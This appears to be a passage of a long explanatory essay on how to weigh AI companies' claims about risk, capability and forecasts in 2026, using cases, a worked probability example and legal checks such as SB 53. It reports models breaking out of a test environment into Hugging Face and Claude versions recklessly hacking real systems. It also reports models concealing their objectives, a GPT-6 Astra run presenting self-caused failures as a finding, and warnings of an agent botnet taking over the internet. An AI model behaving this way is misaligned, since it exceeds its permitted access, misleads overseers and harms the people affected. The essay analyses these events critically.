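OpenAI then revealed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, announced that he was leaving the industry. Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* quotes him accusing them of "gambling with our lives" and saying that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

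Four days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. He thought the Hugging Face break-in showed how a large group of AI agents could cooperate on attacks nobody had asked for. Unlike most warnings about AI, his included a timeframe for when a danger might become feasible. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

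Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China.

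### Marketing, distraction and regulatory capture

Many critics think fear helps sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies asking for record investments need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could cause extinction. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) calls such warnings "criti-hype", a term for criticism that both depends on hype and adds to it.

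Both articles allow that the warnings may be sincere. Serazio calls them part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", and Richard Seymour, who wrote the Jacobin article, does not doubt that Coxon believes what he says. In that case nobody has misstated anything, even if the warnings are good for business, and the warnings may also be true.

It isn't clear that these warnings are good for business. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, so companies seem to prefer a more cheerful message in their advertising. Investors may want to hear something different. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the share prospectus it published on 26 October. The company also warned there that the whole insurance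 industry might be unable to cover the damage from one AI catastrophe.

So Anthropic did not tell the public that AI might end humanity while assuring investors that it wouldn't. This is only modest evidence of sincerity, however, because investors can sue over a serious risk that a company left out of its prospectus but have little reason to sue over one it included.

Other critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes this argument in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), pointing out that armies already use AI systems to kill people. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that talk of extinction distracts ordinary readers from existing harms, but they did not test legislators.

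The charge of distraction fits Amodei poorly. He based his September essay partly on a real break-in that embarrassed the industry, and in June his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for rules to make autonomous weapons answerable to courts and legislation. The charge fits him better on data centres, because he described public hostility to them as largely an outlet for broader economic worries.

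Regulatory capture, in which firms shape their own regulation to their advantage, is harder to rule out. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Amodei's June proposal would require outside testing only for models above a computing-power threshold, which would spare most small firms. But a rival that grew past the threshold would have to pay for tests like those Anthropic already runs.

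In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but objects that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. Amodei wants every leading company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Karpf predicts that evaluators who sit beside much better-paid staff will eventually apply for jobs there, and he compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. This objection to the plan is serious, but Karpf is less fair when he says Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block the release of dangerous models.

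The warnings would be more convincing if they clearly went against the interests of the people making them. But Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf adds that Anthropic was winning the race and did not delay its listing. A company in the lead has less to lose from a rule that slows everyone down.

OpenAI made more visible sacrifices. It told the Associated Press that it had paused training of its most advanced models, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that it put off its stock market listing for the year while it worked on safety. But it may have had other reasons for delaying the listing. In April, *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) had mentioned tension between Altman and the company's finance chief over whether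 it was ready to go public.

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Trump said in February that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The refusal suggests that the company will give up money over some risks, but it is weak evidence about whether its leaders expect AI to escape human control.

### Alexander's reply

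Alexander calls the stories about marketing, distraction and capture "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and that any such plot would be "incredibly dumb".

His evidence on outside experts includes a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Some former employees risked money to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares.

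On the leaders, Alexander cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei discussed the dangers of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). Amodei did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said he hoped companies could be made to cooperate on safety as more of them joined the field.

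This is good evidence against the claim that Amodei invented the danger to sell shares in 2026, but weaker support for his particular forecasts. He could have feared superintelligence since 2013 and still exaggerated how soon a group of agents might take over the internet, although no private estimate contradicting his public one has come to light.

Alexander's evidence also has gaps. Hinton worked at Google until he quit in 2023, although Alexander writes that neither he nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. The third winner of the 2018 award, Yann LeCun, says he isn't worried. Alexander notes that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company, which suggests a motive, but LeCun dismissed such fears for years before he founded it. If a long record shows that Amodei is sincere, it shows the same about LeCun, and they cannot both be right about the danger.

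The survey shows even more clearly that honest experts can be wrong. The same researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. The researchers had underestimated AI, so their mistake does not support the view that the danger is exaggerated. But since they were wrong by nearly three decades about mathematics, a subject close to their own, they may also have badly misjudged the risk of extinction, in either direction.

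Alexander's first two arguments also don't rebut Karpf's objection, because Karpf already accepts that Amodei means what he says. A sincere executive can favour rules that suit his company, perhaps without noticing, just as the debaters came to believe in the side they had drawn. Alexander's third argument, that the plot would be dumb, is a stronger reply to the charge of capture, because a company hoping to win favourable rules would hardly have chosen a message the president was calling a hoax.

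### Claims of a Chinese crash programme

A company can also win support by saying that an adversary is ahead. According to Kanchwala's summary of a New Yorker investigation, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

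When officials asked for evidence, Altman reportedly answered, "I've heard things." He made similar claims at several meetings and promised proof that never arrived. Intelligence officials investigated and found no sign of such a project. One of them told the New Yorker that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

If the report is accurate, Altman made a claim far beyond what he could support to people who could have funded him. It is harder to say whether he believed it. China published a national plan in July 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and rumours about secret projects may have circulated with it. The official's remark about a sales pitch, made years later, is an inference about Altman's motive. Like the engineer who gives the ministry a firm date, Altman may not have known whether what he said was true.

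Kanchwala also reports that Altman stressed competition with China to government officials and the need for international caution to audiences worried about safety. These positions are compatible, but someone who fears an arms race has a strong reason to check a rumour before telling one government that another has already started. One proposal at OpenAI was to encourage countries such as China and Russia to bid against each other for its technology. The proposal would have been strange if one of those countries was already running a crash programme, though the idea may not have been Altman's.

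In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's report gave no real evidence for this. The report described heavy Chinese spending on AI and related technologies, but a government might spend that money to improve its factories and army without trying to build AGI.

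The claim had some basis. The founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek had said publicly that he was aiming for AGI, and within months his models had impressed American researchers. But Helberg's statement conflated one company's ambition with a state crash programme. Lawrence and Alvarez had made a similar leap about the Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1949. The commissioners at least published their case, so Lovely could see how little evidence supported it, whereas the officials who met Altman in 2017 had to investigate for themselves.

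People who want faster AI development and people who worry about its dangers can both use claims about a race. Trump's officials cite competition with China as a reason not to slow down, while Amodei uses it to explain why he builds AI at all, writing that holding back would place the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers".

### Playing down problems to avoid rules

In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, warned that AI companies might one day promote doubt about the dangers of superintelligence to avoid regulation, as tobacco companies had done with smoking. Baum thought most scepticism at the time was honest debate, but he expected such a campaign to work well because the subject was so uncertain and there were plenty of sincere sceptics to quote.

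He was right about the motive but only partly right about who would act on it. In 2026 the loudest warnings came from some of the biggest AI companies, while much of the public doubt came from politicians, investors and rival firms. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's science advisory council, blamed the calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". AI investors have an interest in avoiding a slowdown, but this does not show that Sacks privately takes the warnings seriously.

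The clearest false reassurance came in 2023 from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. Advocates of safety rules often pointed out that language models are "black boxes", meaning that nobody can explain how they reach their answers, even though engineers can inspect every number inside them. The firm told a British House of Lords committee studying how to regulate the models that recent advances had "resolved this issue".

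They had not. In May 2023 OpenAI researchers published one of the most ambitious attempts to explain a language model, in which they used GPT-4 to describe what each of the 307,200 artificial neurons in GPT-2 responds to. Only a little over 1,000 of the descriptions, about one in 300, scored well. GPT-2 was by then four years old and far simpler than the models the committee was worried about.

The firm's statement was false, it served the firm's interest, and it went to people who were deciding on rules. But there is no evidence of what its writers believed. They may have read about real progress and mistaken it for a solution, which would still have been careless because almost any researcher in the field could have corrected them. Three years later, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure whether they were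 behaving as intended "may decline".

In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that AI had not significantly sped up its research, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and an internal index of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate. The laboratory attributed one new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

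Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

A suspicious reader will notice that each account was convenient when it was given. In September Amodei had suggested an international "speed limit" on self-improving AI, so a laboratory that reported a large speed-up in October would have strengthened the case for one. By late November the subject was how quickly Google was releasing new models, and self-improvement sounded impressive.

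However, both accounts can be true. AI might do a large share of the work while progress continues at its old rate, for example because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. "Recursive self-improvement" can also mean anything from help with coding to a system that designs its successor alone. The October account deserves more weight because it included measurements, while the November one was a remark in an interview. Neither shows that anyone at Google DeepMind said something they did not believe.

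### The forecasting record

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. If they had routinely exaggerated what their products would soon do, their forecasts should have been far too optimistic.

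Some of the misses were large. In the table, FrontierMath is a test of difficult mathematics and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of difficult programming. The time horizon is the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
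| Time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about both tests than most forecasters, and in 2025 people accused him of believing the companies' hype. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematical problem by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

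Todd also has a stake in the subject, since he co-founded 80,000 Hours, an organisation that encourages people to work on the risks of AI. But he published his own failures, and anyone can check the scores.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a less flattering record. By August 2026 it had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as misses, including Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by then. Five predictions are too few to show much, especially when the site selects for prominence. The ledger also marks a prediction wrong if it misses its date, while Todd looks at how late it was. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies, so his forecast was too early and too broad but not absurd.

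The leaders' optimism might be salesmanship, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to start AI companies. Some forecasters with no AI product to sell also predicted faster progress than occurred. After leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario described. He and Lifland later raised this estimate to about 75%.

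These forecasts were mostly about test scores and revenue, and forecasting those well does not make someone a good judge of catastrophe. Todd notes that AI's abilities had grown faster than most forecasters expected, but that, as they predicted, it had not yet had large effects on employment or economic growth. Amodei's warning about the internet can be checked between March and September 2027. If no such takeover has happened by then, he may have been wrong, or the companies may have slowed down and improved their safeguards because he and others warned them.

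## How to read a claim about what AI can do

Company leaders' forecasts have been only slightly too optimistic on average, but that average is little help in judging a particular claim, especially when nobody outside the company has used the model. A reader can still work out exactly what the speaker is claiming, ask what the speaker would have said if the claim were false, look for checks by outsiders, and compare public statements with private or legally binding ones.

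### Questions to ask

Exact wording matters because one headline can cover several claims. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was studying the company at the time. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that these figures measure different things, since an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run. A LessWrong discussion, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*, raised the same problem about an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. One low-confidence estimate there was about 1.55.

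A speaker's motives suggest whether they would have made the same claim if it were false. In September OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. Limiting access reduces sales, so OpenAI probably would not have said this about a weak model. But calling a product dangerously good at hacking also advertises it, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to impress investors while reassuring governments.

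Private versions of a claim are rarely available, but METR has seen one. Brinsa compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public claim is not clearly a misstatement. But the public version left out the company's doubt, so readers would have thought it had ruled out a doubling. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

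Readers can also compare what a company tells different audiences. During cybersecurity tests, versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, broke into real companies' systems because a testing error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Yet Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real. A model can be reckless without having bad goals, but a legislator who read only the letter would have blamed the misconfiguration and not the models' behavior. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later walked the letter back, and that Amodei agreed the company could have handled the matter better.

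### A worked example

Suppose a developer announces that its new model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Before the announcement, a reader thought there was a 20% chance that such a model could do this. She expects the developer to claim the ability 95% of the time if the model has it, and 50% of the time if it doesn't.

Imagine 1,000 such models. Of these, 200 have the ability, and their developers claim it for 190. The other 800 lack it, but their developers claim it for 400. So 190 of the 590 claims are true, and the reader should now put the chance at 32%.

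Next, an independent laboratory tests the model. Its test is positive for 90% of models with the ability and 5% of those without. Of the 590 models whose developers claimed the ability, 171 that have it would test positive, and so would 20 that don't. After a positive result, the chance that the model has the ability therefore rises to 171 in 191, or just under 90%.

| What the reader has learned | Chance that the model has the ability |
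|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| The developer does not claim it | 2% |
| The developer claims it | 32% |
| The developer claims it and the test is negative | 5% |
| The developer claims it and the test is positive | Just under 90% |
| The developer claims it and publishes one positive test out of five | 68% |

Passing the test is stronger evidence than the developer's claim because models without the ability rarely pass. A positive result is 18 times as likely if the model has the ability as if it doesn't, while the developer's claim is 1.9 times as likely. If the developer would make the claim whether or not the model had the ability, the claim would give the reader no information, as in the cheap-talk model with a large bias.

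The last row is for a developer that commissioned five separate tests and would publish any positive result. A model without the ability has about a 23% chance of passing at least one. The reader therefore needs to know who chose which results to publish, as well as who ran the test.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

Machine-checked proofs are the easiest evidence to verify. The prover writes every step in a formal language such as Lean, and anyone can run a program to check each one, so the prover's motives hardly matter. The cryptographer Matthew Green warns in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that people still have to check the wording of the theorem. For example, a proof that a program never reveals a password in its output does not rule out someone guessing the password from how long the program takes to run.

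A working attack on a cipher is almost as easy to check. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. Green explains that the attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, so Anthropic could hand over the code and let others confirm that it forges signatures. HAWK's designers withdrew the method the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Because they had reason to defend their own work, their withdrawal was a strong claim against interest.

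The same announcement included a faster attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Green says such speed-ups are harder to confirm because nobody can just run the code and see a result. Experts have to check the reasoning instead. Anthropic said neither attack affected any system in use.

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, are harder to check because their makers usually keep the questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a test on which no earlier model had passed 2%. Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch said the company had agreed verbally not to train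 on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding, and Epoch admitted it should have been more open.

The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That model was different, probably used less computing power and faced a somewhat different set of problems, so this result does not show that OpenAI cheated. But readers in December could not have known how much the score depended on those details.

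Even an honest benchmark score can mislead people about practical work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons, including that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch therefore graded models by hand on its own staff's tasks. In October 2026 the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, so a person still had to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not produce an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

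*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) had results for six newer and older models by November, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 beat OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 percentage points, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's combined benchmark index. Outsiders cannot easily repeat this grading, and the graders were judging whether AI could do their own organisation's jobs. However, they had dropped a chart-making task in October because a model could usually do it in one try. Dropping it showed good faith, but it also made AI's average on the remaining tasks look worse.

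Risk reports are even harder to check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because the safeguards were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

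The reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it, though it did neither. The public therefore learns that three informed people broadly accept the conclusion that the risk is low, but doesn't learn the argument for it, and nobody can test that conclusion by running it on a computer.

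### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, the companies said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "aren't an immediate threat to the public" (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, new methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

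This is a much weaker claim than the rumours that Anthropic had broken RSA, one of the most widely used ciphers. The companies name no algorithm, and a "weakness" could be anything from a slight speed-up to an attack that would still take impossibly long, to a method that recovers secret keys in an afternoon. The weaknesses are probably in public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret key or sign messages, because the companies urge people to switch to the post-quantum standards that replace it.

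The companies probably did find something. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had joined two other federal bodies in announcing that American companies had disclosed such discoveries. Two rival companies could have invented them only by agreeing on a story and then fooling or recruiting the government's own experts.

The reassurance is much weaker evidence, because the companies and officials might say "no immediate threat" even if a practical attack were close, to prevent panic while people changed their systems. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) relies too heavily on the statement's wording when it takes it as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent.

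The companies' plans are better evidence. Both intend to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now, and their critical systems sooner. They would be unlikely to hurry if they thought the weaknesses were harmless. But the date is not evidence that they can safely wait until 2027, since they may be moving as fast as they can.

In a separate notice on 2 December, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but the three agencies together found no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both may be right, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once a method exists.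 This matters greatly for a military secret that must be kept for thirty years, but very little for yesterday's card payment.

The NSA reportedly went further in private. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Neither the companies nor the agency had confirmed the request when Faisal wrote. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. It is unclear whether all of them paused the research.

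A private request is more informative than a public warning because the NSA was not trying to impress an audience. But the request is direct evidence of how worried the agency was, and weaker evidence of how feasible an attack is. Someone who put the chance of a successful attack at only 5% might still ask for a pause because the damage would be so great. Officials also feared that China might steal the work, according to VandeHei. And because the NSA breaks codes itself, it may want as few people as possible to know a new way to do it.

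The companies had interests too. They argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser in support. That may well be true, but a company that wanted to continue its research would also say it.

The discoveries are probably real, but outsiders cannot tell how close they are to a working attack. A company with a working attack could prove it without revealing the method by decrypting messages that outsiders had encrypted. A company with only a partial shortcut could not do this, and other laboratories would learn from a successful demonstration that the attack was possible. Someone who runs a website does not need to settle the question, because future quantum computers threaten the same public-key methods, so switching to quantum-resistant ones is worthwhile anyway.

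### What makes a false claim costly

California has the most direct rule. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of a 2025 law known as SB 53, bars companies that train the most powerful models from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models, or about how they manage that risk. *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The ban's wording covers exaggerated danger as well as false reassurance.

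Legislators weakened the rule before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, the changes included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At their July 2026 revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $1 million about every five minutes. Legislators also exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest experts who turn out to be wrong, but a sincere claim can still break the law if it was careless.

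The rule also applies only to developers. It would not have covered Andreessen Horowitz's claim that researchers had solved the "black box" problem, because the firm does not train such models. A commenter on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* objects that the rule encourages companies to avoid discussing catastrophic risk, since silence is safer than a statement that a court might call misleading.

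PolicyRisk notes that only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. But the central allegation, according to the Los Angeles Times, was that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, which concerns the company's conduct more than its statements.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, including about what AI can do. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, although independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. This power works best when someone can buy the product and test it, and is much harder to use against a policy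 essay or a private briefing to officials.

Under American securities law, a company that sells shares to the public is liable for a materially false statement in its registration documents even if nobody meant to mislead. But in *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong, although a company can still mislead by leaving out facts about how it reached that opinion. These rules protect investors, so a danger to everyone else counts only as far as it affects the value of the shares. They also make it safer to list a risk than to omit it, which is why Anthropic's prospectus was only modest evidence of sincerity.

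Employees can expose a false claim that outsiders cannot check. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Newspapers are not on that list. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators also removed contractors from the protection. The public may never see what an employee reports, because the California Legislature's *Cal SB53 artificial intelligence models large developers* exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

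Outside auditors can compare a company's claims with its internal records. Preparing for an audit can also help a company find what it missed, before the auditor has read anything. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident.

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research went deeper than its October review. Between August and October 2026, METR saw internal measurements and interviewed researchers. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. That concern is reasonable, and METR could still publish its main conclusions. However, readers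 have to trust METR's estimate that AI sped up the research about two times, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR has nevertheless published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold. An auditor with legal powers could do more, especially at a company that did not want to cooperate.

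All these checks work worst for models that companies use but have not released. No customer can test such a model, and METR neither requested nor received permission to try Anthropic's. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The state keeps these summaries confidential, so only officials can compare them with the companies' public statements.

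A company can also avoid making promises it might break. Mowshowitz lists the criticism that Anthropic's compliance framework contains nothing binding about models the company uses only internally. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. But if a company has promised nothing about a model, nobody can accuse it of misstating whether it kept its promises. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models and occasionally slows them, so the federal government knows more than the public, but the NSA does this largely in secret.

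### When an interested source is right

None of this justifies rejecting every claim that benefits the speaker. In the worked example, the developer would make the claim half the time even if it were false, yet hearing it still raised the chance that it was true from 20% to 32%. A claim would lower that chance only if developers made such claims more often when they were false than when they were true. Someone who treats every such claim as evidence of the opposite will therefore judge less accurately than someone who ignores them all.

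Ignoring claims from interested parties can also lead to mistakes. Anthropic had an obvious interest in announcing that its model had defeated HAWK, but anyone who dismissed the news as publicity would have been proved wrong within a day. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath was a good reason to question o3's score on the test, but it didn't show that AI was bad at mathematics. Within two years, newer models had solved nearly all of the test.

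The people who check these claims also have interests. Epoch has taken money from OpenAI, METR works in a building that also hosts some AI company staff, and the NSA has an interest in breaking codes. A reader who excluded them all would be left mostly with people who have never seen the models' internal results, so she would do better to ask each of them for something she can check, such as code she can run, test conditions fixed in advance, or a list of what the company redacted.
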